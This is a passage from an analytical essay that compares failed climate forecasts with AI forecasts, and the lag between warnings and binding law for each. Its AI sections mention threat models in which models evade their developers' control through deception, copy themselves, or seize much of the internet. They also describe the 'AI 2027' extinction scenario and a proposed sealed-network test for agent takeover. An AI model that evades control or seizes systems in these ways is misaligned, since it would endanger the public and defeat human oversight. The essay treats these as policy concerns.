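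In 2003 Senator James Inhofe relied on a 1975 Newsweek story called "The Cooling World", but none of the four scientists it named had made a forecast. The same year James Schlesinger, a former energy secretary, quoted a 1972 government report as saying that the present warm period should be ending. According to Peterson and colleagues, he left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, which said that human interference had possibly or even probably put the climate on a different path.

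The second case began with a June 1989 interview with Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme. Associated Press' *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (1989) reported that he thought "entire nations could be wiped off the face of the Earth" if the warming trend was not reversed by 2000. Critics often read this as a forecast that countries would be under water by 2000. Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) points out that 2000 was Brown's deadline for action, and that he was not a climate scientist. He expected the sea to rise by up to three feet (about 0.9 metres), which was within the range of 0.31 to 1.1 metres that the first IPCC report projected by 2100 if emissions stayed high.

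Another of Brown's claims should still count as a failed prediction. He said that governments had ten years before the greenhouse effect went "beyond human control", but Snopes found no such deadline in the studies behind the story. The ten years ended in 2000, and governments can still limit the warming, because little more would follow if net carbon dioxide emissions stopped. He was less wrong about coastlines, because the sea would keep rising for centuries even then.

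The forecast of 50 million climate refugees by 2010 changed as people repeated it. Norman Myers, an Oxford environmental scientist, estimated in his 2005 paper *Environmental Refugees* that there had been at least 25 million environmental refugees in 1995, and wrote that the number "could well double" by 2010. His total included people who had left because of soil erosion, deforestation and dams. He discussed global warming separately, as something that could later displace 200 million people.

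In October 2005, the United Nations University's press release *Environmental refugees to top 50 million in 5 years* mentioned predictions of "as many as 50 million" by 2010. Its headline turned this upper limit into a minimum. A French newspaper then used the figure on a map of "climate refugees", and the UN Environment Programme put the map on its website.

In April 2011 the journalist Gavin Atkins noticed that populations were growing in several places on the map. The agency took the map down, and a spokesman told Spiegel Online, "It is not a UNEP prediction" (Bojanowski 2011). Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* (2011) explains that people could have been forced to leave a place even if its population grew. But it also quotes Stephen Castles, a migration scholar at Oxford, who called the figure "absolute nonsense", and notes that Myers had admitted to "heroic extrapolations". Nobody had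 a reliable way to count environmental refugees in either 1995 or 2010, so the forecast cannot be clearly judged right or wrong. That is a fault in the forecast, and the UN agencies should have disclosed it when they publicised the figure.

The ice-free Arctic is the clearest failed prediction of the four. In December 2007 Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School told a scientific meeting that his team's model projected ice-free Arctic summers by 2013. According to the BBC's *Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'*, he added that the date might already be "too conservative", because the model did not include that September's record low. Other teams' dates ranged from about 2040 to 2100. Mark Serreze of the National Snow and Ice Data Center favoured 2030 and thought Maslowski "a little aggressive", but said he would not be surprised if Maslowski was right. Al Gore cited the analysis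 that week in his Nobel Peace Prize speech.

Maslowski stood by his prediction the next year. The Observer's *Meltdown in the Arctic is speeding up* (2008) quotes him as seeing "a very clear indication" that the Arctic would be free of summer ice in five years. In September 2013 about 5 million square kilometres of ice remained. By then he had published another date, 2016 give or take three years, which has also passed. Pidcock (2013) explains in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time* that this date came from extending the past decline in ice volume, assuming that the processes behind it would not change.

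The Arctic minimum in September 2026 was 4.60 million square kilometres, more than four times the level scientists usually call ice-free. The National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports that the 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) finds a 34% decline since the early 1980s but no significant trend since 2007. Maslowski correctly warned that the ice was declining but greatly overestimated the speed. Most of the IPCC's models underestimated the speed of the losses up to 2013.

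### The record of published climate models

Critics rarely list the predictions that came true. For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. They included every early paper they could find that gave both a future temperature path and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. Ten projections matched the warming that followed, four were too warm, and three were too cool.

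A climate modeller can get the physics right and still predict the wrong temperature because people emit more or less than expected. To separate the two errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared how strongly temperature responded to forcing, the change that gases and particles make to the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. For each model and for the real world, they calculated F × ΔT/ΔF′, where ΔT is the warming, ΔF′ is the change in forcing over the same period, and F is 3.7, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

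In 1988, James Hansen presented the Senate with warming projections for three emissions scenarios. His team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible" and wrote that emissions in Scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality". Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%, partly because its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. The forcing was too high mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more ozone-depleting chemicals, some of which the Montreal Protocol then restricted. After adjusting for the forcing, his model was roughly 21% too sensitive (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), an error within the uncertainty of the measurements.

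In the scores below, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that temperature would not change.

| Projection | Forcing grew faster than in reality by | Score for temperature | Score after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, Scenario A | 97% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, Scenario B | 27% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 55% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

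Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper projected too little warming and had the lowest temperature score, 0.19. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a critic of Santer's fingerprint study, argued to Congress that Hansen's projections had failed, but showed only Scenario A.

One member of Hausfather's team works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but the team published its data and code, so others can repeat the test. A more important limit is that the test covers only global average temperature. Brown, Myers and Maslowski made wrong predictions about coastlines, migration and ice, and a good record on temperature does not make forecasts of those things reliable.

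### Radiologists, GPT-2 and "AI 2027"

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was present, separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on the first subject but not the second.

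The advice was bad. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that US training posts grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025, and that there was still a shortage. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

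The prediction was more accurate for narrow tasks. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a 2017 model could already detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one kind of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them. Gans adds that diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, that regulators require new approval for a retrained model, and that insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis. Some of these obstacles would remain even if AI read every scan perfectly.

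A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton* proposed scoring the ten-year version of Hinton's prediction in November 2026. The commenter suggested asking whether AI could replace radiologists if the law allowed it, which is a fairer test than counting jobs. Still, the five-year version failed. If "completely obvious" is read as 95% confidence, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

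AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton conceded the error, saying he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings* reports his later estimate that he was off by about a factor of three. That would move the date to about 2031 and give critics a new prediction to check.

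OpenAI made hardly any predictions when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The program could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and OpenAI withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The company listed possible misuses such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. Newspapers shortened this to a claim that the program was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

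OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a date, so its caution cannot count as a failed forecast. Whether the caution was justified is still open to question, since it caused a nine-month delay and this particular model turned out to do little harm. But in 2024 OpenAI reported that propagandists were using its much stronger models to write articles and comments, which was close to what it had feared.

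Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, it later kills nearly everyone. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group later judged that progress in 2025, on the measures it had predicted, was about two-thirds as fast as expected. In the spring of 2026 it moved its dates back toward the original ones.

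As of December 2026, the scenario's main events are not yet due, but some critics have already treated its first revision as an admission that the scenario had failed. Revising a forecast in both directions as evidence arrives is what forecasters should do. The writers share some blame for the confusion, because they put their most likely year in the title and gave their medians elsewhere.

### Tasks that sceptics thought AI could not do

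In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it "may" be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. This is only a weak miss by the rules above, because Hut was not an AI specialist and said "may".

Yann LeCun, an expert, confidently predicted in a January 2022 interview that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering questions about this correctly. Their answers count against his argument even if they don't prove understanding, because he had argued that no text contained the information.

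The economist Bryan Caplan set better terms in January 2023, when he bet that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. He made the bet after ChatGPT got a D on one of them. GPT-4 earned an A on one of the exams that March.

The best-documented miss comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, because its participants gave probabilities. The superforecasters, who thought extinction from AI very unlikely, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters score 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84, about as bad as Hinton's 0.90. This is a reason not to assume that the calmer forecasters understand the pace of AI better, though one question does not discredit their estimate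 of extinction risk, which involves much more than mathematical skill.

These cases suggest that AI has tended to pass well-defined tests sooner than people predicted, but has been slower than predicted to replace occupations.

### Amodei's six months to a year

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not do more on safeguards, according to ABC News. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it describes a possible capability rather than predicting a takeover. The period runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so it would be too early to call the warning a failure before the period ends.

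"Take over the internet" also needs a definition. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008, but nobody would say it took over the internet. A reasonable test might require agents to seize a large share of the machines that run important services and hold them for days while people try to remove the agents. The outside evaluators Amodei promised to admit could test for this on a sealed network.

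| By 12 September 2027 | If companies spent much more time on safeguards | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over much of the internet | The danger was worse than he said | Hit |
| No takeover, but tests show that agents could do it without the new safeguards | Hit on ability; the safeguards may have helped | Hit |
| No takeover, and tests show that agents could not do it even without safeguards | Miss | Miss |
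| No takeover, and nobody runs a test | No score | No score, but some evidence against him |

How much a miss should count against Amodei depends on the probability he had in mind. A miss should damage his credibility if he meant 80%, but if he meant 10%, the most likely result was always that agents would not be able to do it. He could publish a figure now, and until he does, his supporters and critics can choose the reading that suits them.

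### How critics use the list

Critics usually remove a qualification from the prediction. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions, gives 2021 as the date for Hinton's forecast and leaves out his "might be 10 years". The Western Journal's *Flashback to 1989*, published in 2019, presented Brown's remark as a United Nations prediction. People who publicized the warnings had often made this criticism easier. An Associated Press headline had already attributed Brown's view to the UN, Gore had given Maslowski's outlying date a worldwide audience, and a UN agency had displayed the refugee map.

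Critics also use a failed prediction as evidence against a different claim. Two days before Amodei's warning, Bolt (2026) used Hinton's radiology prediction to argue against AI "doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, published on the conservative website Townhall. Bolt wrote that the list of things experts get wrong about AI was growing along with the fear of it. But Hinton made the prediction in 2016 while praising what AI could do for medicine, not while warning of a catastrophe. His error is relevant to how fast AI will change the world, and so to the timing of any danger, but it is little evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

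Another Fortune commentary, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), pointed out in November that the San Francisco Bay Area was short 600 imaging technicians. But technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images.

Some critics apply the same charge of alarmism to both warnings. The climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That? keeps a timeline of failed climate predictions. On 11 September it published *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026), with the summary "Hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday." The summary is true, but researchers who cited the July break-ins mostly treated them as evidence for a smaller claim, that developers could not fully control their models. The site's contributors do not all agree about AI. A guest post there the same year complained that governments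 dismiss the risk from it.

The joint charge is weak as an argument about evidence. Maslowski's model of sea ice and Amodei's view of AI agents have no data, methods or people in common, so an error in one is almost no evidence of an error in the other. But the same reporters and editors cover both warnings, and they prefer early, certain dates to later or merely possible ones. A reader who has seen many such headlines turn out wrong is right to distrust the next one, and should then check what the person who made the prediction actually said.

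### When past misses are a fair reason for doubt

A failed prediction is a fair reason to doubt a new one if the first was confident and both came from the same person or method and concerned the same kind of thing. Maslowski's extrapolations meet these conditions, so after the failed predictions for 2013 and 2019, a third date from the same method deserves little weight. It is also fair to multiply Hinton's timelines for AI's effect on jobs by about three, since he has admitted an error of roughly that size.

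Doubt is also fair when someone keeps moving a date without explaining why, or never accepts that a prediction failed. Myers still called his figure of 50 million "very cautious" in 2011, although he had no count to support it. Hinton and Kokotajlo said openly that their predictions had been too early, which is a reason to take their later estimates more seriously.

Experts have predicted AI advances in general both too early and too late, so their record supports a wider range of dates, not simply later ones. A government that planned around Hinton's forecast would have trained too few doctors, and one that planned around the superforecasters' forecasts would have been surprised by what AI could do in 2025.

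## How long the gap between warning and law has been in each case

Governments made binding rules about both dangers while forecasters still disagreed. A treaty limiting emissions came into force 17 years after global warming became front-page news in 1988. About three years after the AI warnings of 2023, the European Union gained the power to fine developers who neglect catastrophic risks. But the EU had proposed its law two years before those warnings, and the law doesn't limit how capable an AI model may be.

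### What the climate treaties bound states to

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. The IPCC could only report. In December 1990, a few months after its first report, the Assembly opened talks on a treaty. According to *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a legal history, governments had rejected a plan to put the talks under the IPCC's two parent agencies and chosen a committee open to every UN member. The committee finished in about 15 months. IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* dates the adoption of the resulting convention, the first treaty on climate change, to 9 May 1992 and its entry into force to 21 March 1994.

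The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (United Nations, 1992), but it does not define that level. States that joined had to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them, and the richest also had to help poorer countries with money and technology. Developed countries would take measures "with the aim of" returning emissions to their 1990 levels by 2000, as the European Community put it when it approved the convention. A country that took some measures but missed this aim broke no rule, and the United States missed it by about a sixth.

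The negotiators also wrote that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone precautions. But they added that precautions should be cost-effective, so a reluctant government could object to the cost instead of disputing the science.

On 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto talks ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. It was proposed by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution only expressed the "sense of the Senate", and an article reprinted in that day's Congressional Record (1997) calls it a "non-binding measure" with 65 sponsors. It was still effective, because the Senate can ratify a treaty only by a two-thirds majority.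 President Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

In the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. The protocol could take effect only after it was ratified by industrial countries that had together produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced more than a third, so after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the 55% threshold could hardly be met without Russia, which ratified late in 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005. About half of the 17 years since 1988 had been spent reaching an agreement, and the rest ratifying it.

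Every country that did not abandon its Kyoto target met it, although some had to buy credits from others, and much of the reduction came from the earlier collapse of Soviet-era industry. Canada was on course to exceed its target by a wide margin and withdrew before it could be penalized.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own emission target and must submit a new one every five years, but it has no legal duty to reach it. Eighteen years after Byrd and Hagel's resolution, American officials were still trying to avoid a Senate vote. Hours before the agreement was adopted, they had "shall" changed to "should" in a clause on emission targets, because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent.

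### National laws, and what happened to emissions

Some national laws came much sooner than the treaties. Finland introduced a carbon tax in January 1990, less than two years after Hansen's Senate testimony, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991. The Finnish tax was equivalent to little more than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was far stronger. It legally required the government to cut emissions by 80% by 2050, with a limit for each five-year period, and in 2019 Parliament raised the goal to net zero. British emissions have fallen by more than half since 1990, mostly after 2008, though the Act was not the only reason.

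A national law can also let courts apply a treaty. Uganda gave the 1992 convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement the force of law in 2021, but exempted itself from the provisions for developed countries, which contain the emission limits. The US Congress has never capped the country's carbon dioxide emissions or put a general price on them. The magazine Resources counts carbon prices among the policies that researchers have worked out in detail but Washington has not adopted.

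| Year | Step | New duties for states | World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Founding of the IPCC | None | about 22 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Reports and policies, but no limit | about 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol agreed | None until in force | about 24 |
| 2005 | Kyoto Protocol in force | Limits for industrial countries from 2008 | about 30 |
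| 2015 | Paris Agreement | A new target every five years, with no duty to reach it | about 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | None | about 38 |

World emissions grew by more than a third between the creation of the IPCC and the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. They kept growing afterwards, mostly in countries that Kyoto did not limit, though more slowly after the Paris Agreement. They might have grown faster without the treaties, but the year a binding rule took effect is a poor guide to when the danger began to shrink.

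### AI: declarations, an order and two laws

The first official responses to the AI warnings of 2023 were promises. By September, 15 American companies had given President Joe Biden voluntary commitments on testing and security, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it created no duties. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Bletchley declaration had 28 signatories and that the tone had changed by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The New Delhi declaration is also not binding. Only one of its seven themes is about security and trust, and the others include economic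 growth, access to AI resources and training for workers.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further, using a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of their safety tests. The models it was meant to cover included ones that could help make biological weapons or evade human control through deception. But most of the order was addressed to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, describes it as applying mainly to the government and as "now defunct". Agencies met their deadlines for the first nine months. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and Congress had passed no law to replace it.

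The European Union's AI Act is the most important binding rule so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first parts to apply had little to do with catastrophe. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight practices banned since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

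The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act's *Recital 110* mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city". Recitals explain the law and impose no duties, but the binding articles require developers to assess and reduce such risks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks include loss of human control. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page says developers should evaluate their models, especially before first putting them on the market.

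If a developer breaks these rules, the Commission can restrict the model's sale and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator" in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

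California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses catastrophe more directly than any of the other measures. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions.

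### The White House Accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI of any kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

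1. Developers monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice it is not binding. The text says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called it "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Neither remark is wrong, but only Amodei's implies that more should follow.

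The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. No date applies to the auditors' findings, so a company can meet every deadline before any audit has taken place. A company that broke a public promise might still face a claim that it had misled customers or investors.

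On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Nobody has drafted a text with legal duties, and a British AI bill is to wait until countries agree on principles.

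| Step on AI | Does it bind? | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | In part, until January 2025 | Yes, among many other subjects |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, in force 2024 | Yes | Yes, in its rules for the most advanced models |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes, it is the main subject |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | In part: weapons, cyberattacks and models that hack |
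| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | Not as proposed | Yes, loss of control |

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (June 2026), the company director Stéphane Chatonsky complained that the world takes climate change seriously but does little about AI. He said that AI has no binding treaty and no compulsory safety tests before release. On tests, he overlooked the EU, where a duty to evaluate the most advanced models had applied since August 2025, although nobody could enforce it when he wrote. He was also not quite right about treaties, because the Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but that treaty protects human rights and democracy and was not written to prevent loss of control.

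### The lags

For climate change, the table gives the number of years from each warning to the UN convention of 1992 and to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force in 2005. For AI, it gives the number of years to the AI Act's entry into force in 2024 and to the start of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models in 2026.

| Starting point | Years to the first end point | Years to the second end point |
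|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1965: report to President Johnson | 27 | 40 |
| Climate, 1979: Charney's report | 13 | 26 |
| Climate, 1988: jump in public attention | 4 | 17 |
| AI, 1951: Turing's warnings | 73 | 75 |
| AI, 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 10 | 12 |
| AI, 2023: jump in public attention | 1 | 3 |

Correct arithmetic can support either praise or condemnation of AI policy, depending on which dates are compared. AI policy looks 40 times faster than climate policy if the single year from 2023 to the AI Act is compared with the 40 years from 1965 to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. It looks almost 19 times slower if the 75 years since Turing's warning are compared with the four years from Hansen's testimony to the UN climate convention.

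A fairer comparison starts from similar events and ends with a rule that some authority can enforce. From the first warning, the lag was 109 years for climate (1896 to 2005) and 75 for AI. From the first thorough expert case, taking Charney's report and Bostrom's book as rough equivalents, it was 26 years for climate and 12 for AI. From the jump in public attention, it was 17 years for climate and 3 for AI. The AI lag is shorter each time, by a factor of between about 1.5 and almost 6. But if AI changes faster than the climate does, counting in years makes the response to AI look better than it was, because more can go wrong in each year of delay.

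Even this comparison makes lawmaking on AI look faster, because Kyoto was a treaty among dozens of countries and the AI Act is the law of one bloc. The first climate law in a single jurisdiction was Finland's carbon tax, which came two years after the warnings of 1988. California adopted SB 53 two years after the AI warnings of 2023. The two gaps are the same length, although Finland taxed the cause of the problem, while California mainly required AI developers to document and report risks.

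The three-year figure also overstates the effect of the 2023 warnings. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the law cannot have begun as a response to Hinton or to the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Act took more than three years from its proposal to enter into force and more than five to become enforceable against the developers of the largest models. Legislators added the chapter on those models later, as generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary. The warnings may have shaped that chapter, but they arrived when the bill was already halfway through the legislature. Without that bill, Europe would probably have had to start in 2023 and might still be negotiating. Kyoto had no such head start, since talks on binding limits began only in 1995.

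The length of the gap depends just as much on which law is taken as its end. Kyoto limited the emissions that cause warming. No AI law limits how much computing power a developer may use or how capable its models may become, although the EU can now take a model off its market. If the gap ends only with a general limit on the hazard itself, the climate gap, counted from 1988, is still 17 years, and the AI gap has not ended. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than three months after the statement on extinction, but they deal mostly with content that the government considers harmful.

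The two cases can also be compared three years after the jump in each. At the end of 1991, climate policy consisted of one IPCC report, a few small carbon taxes in northern Europe and treaty talks open to every country. At the end of 2026, AI policy consists of two full editions of an international report, an enforceable law covering a market of 450 million people, a Californian law and a voluntary accord, with no treaty talks on catastrophic risk. So governments have made domestic law faster on AI than on climate, but have been slower to negotiate with each other.

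### Whether fast early steps lead to lasting rules

Within four years of Hansen's 1988 testimony, governments had set up a scientific panel and agreed on a climate treaty, which 158 parties had signed by October 1992. It took another 13 years for any limit on emissions to come into force, and three more for the limits to begin to apply.

Starting with a framework convention had worked much better for the ozone layer. Governments signed one without limits in Vienna in 1985, added limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and had the protocol in force by 1989. The climate negotiators cited both agreements in their preamble and followed the same plan, but took 13 years to get from the framework to limits in force, compared with four for ozone. How quickly governments agree on a framework is therefore a poor guide to how quickly limits will follow. The cost of the limits is probably a better guide,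 since the chemical companies had substitutes to sell by the late 1980s and the oil companies did not.

Early steps help if they commit governments to a next one. The 1992 convention set no limits, but it required its members to meet within a year of its entry into force and every year after that, and to review whether their commitments were adequate. At the first meeting, in 1995, they decided that the commitments were inadequate, which led to the Kyoto Protocol. The Bletchley Declaration also promised further meetings, but it did not require a review of what governments had done, and each new host chose a new subject. Under the White House Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set standards, but neither Congress nor a regulator has to take them up.

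A rule's legal form also affects how easily it can be undone. One signature ended Biden's order, but undoing the AI Act would take a new law that both the European Parliament and the member states accept. They have already softened the act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which moved the rules for many high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. It did not change the date for general-purpose models. SB 53 also has some protection, because senators voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against stopping states from regulating AI, though another Congress could decide differently.

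Binding law is not permanent either. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also announced that it would quit the 1992 convention. Britain's Conservatives, who had supported the Climate Change Act in 2008, promised in October 2025 to repeal it. By then the Act had been in force for 17 years, long enough for Britain to close its last coal power station, which repeal is unlikely to reopen. Europe's power over AI developers is four months old, too new to have produced a change that is as hard to reverse.

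The Manchester Compact will face the difficulty that weakened Bletchley. The G20 presidency changes every year, and South Korea is due to take it over in 2028. If an agreement leaves the next step to the next host, that step may not be taken.

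## Where the climate comparison breaks down

Governments have made binding rules about AI sooner than they did about climate change, but part of the difference may come from the dangers themselves. AI changes faster and has fewer producers, which should shorten the lag between warnings and rules. Other differences should lengthen it: no single number tracks the danger, nobody is sure how to make very capable AI safe, the worst damage could be sudden, and the leading countries are rivals. Climate change may also be the wrong precedent. Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer, and in the 1970s biologists took strict precautions against a danger that turned out to be very small or nonexistent.

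### Speed, and whether a shorter lag is short enough

In August 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compared the carbon dioxide chart from Al Gore's film with a chart by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR's chart tracks the longest programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Bregman gives 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. This 1,440-fold increase amounts to a doubling about every four and a half months. At its recent pace, carbon dioxide would take about 170 years to double from its level in the early 2020s. METR's chart measures programming skill, not danger, but it shows that AI is changing much faster than the atmosphere.

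The speed of AI progress should reduce the number of years between warnings and legislation, because new abilities keep giving legislators a reason to return to the subject. The EU's experience only partly supports this. ChatGPT led legislators to widen the AI Act, but the Act still did not pass quickly.

A lag of fewer years can still take up a larger share of the time available. The table divides each lag, counted from the jump in public attention, by the time from that jump to severe and widespread harm. Nobody knows how long that time is for either danger, so every number in the third column is an assumption.

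| Case | Lag in years | Assumed years to severe harm | Lag divided by time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1988 to 2005 | 17 | 50 | 0.34 |
| AI, 2023 to 2026, harm far off | 3 | 30 | 0.10 |
| AI, harm at a middling distance | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| AI, harm close | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| AI, if a general limit on the technology takes as long as Kyoto did | 17 | 10 | 1.70 |

On these assumptions, governments have used up a smaller share of their available time on AI than on climate if severe harm from AI comes more than about nine years after 2023, and a larger share if it comes sooner. If severe climate harm takes 100 years instead of 50, the break-even point for AI moves to about 18 years. A result above 1, as in the last row, means the rule arrives after the harm. The calculation does not estimate whether the harm will happen, and if it never does, the lag was not too long.

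### Few producers, but rival states

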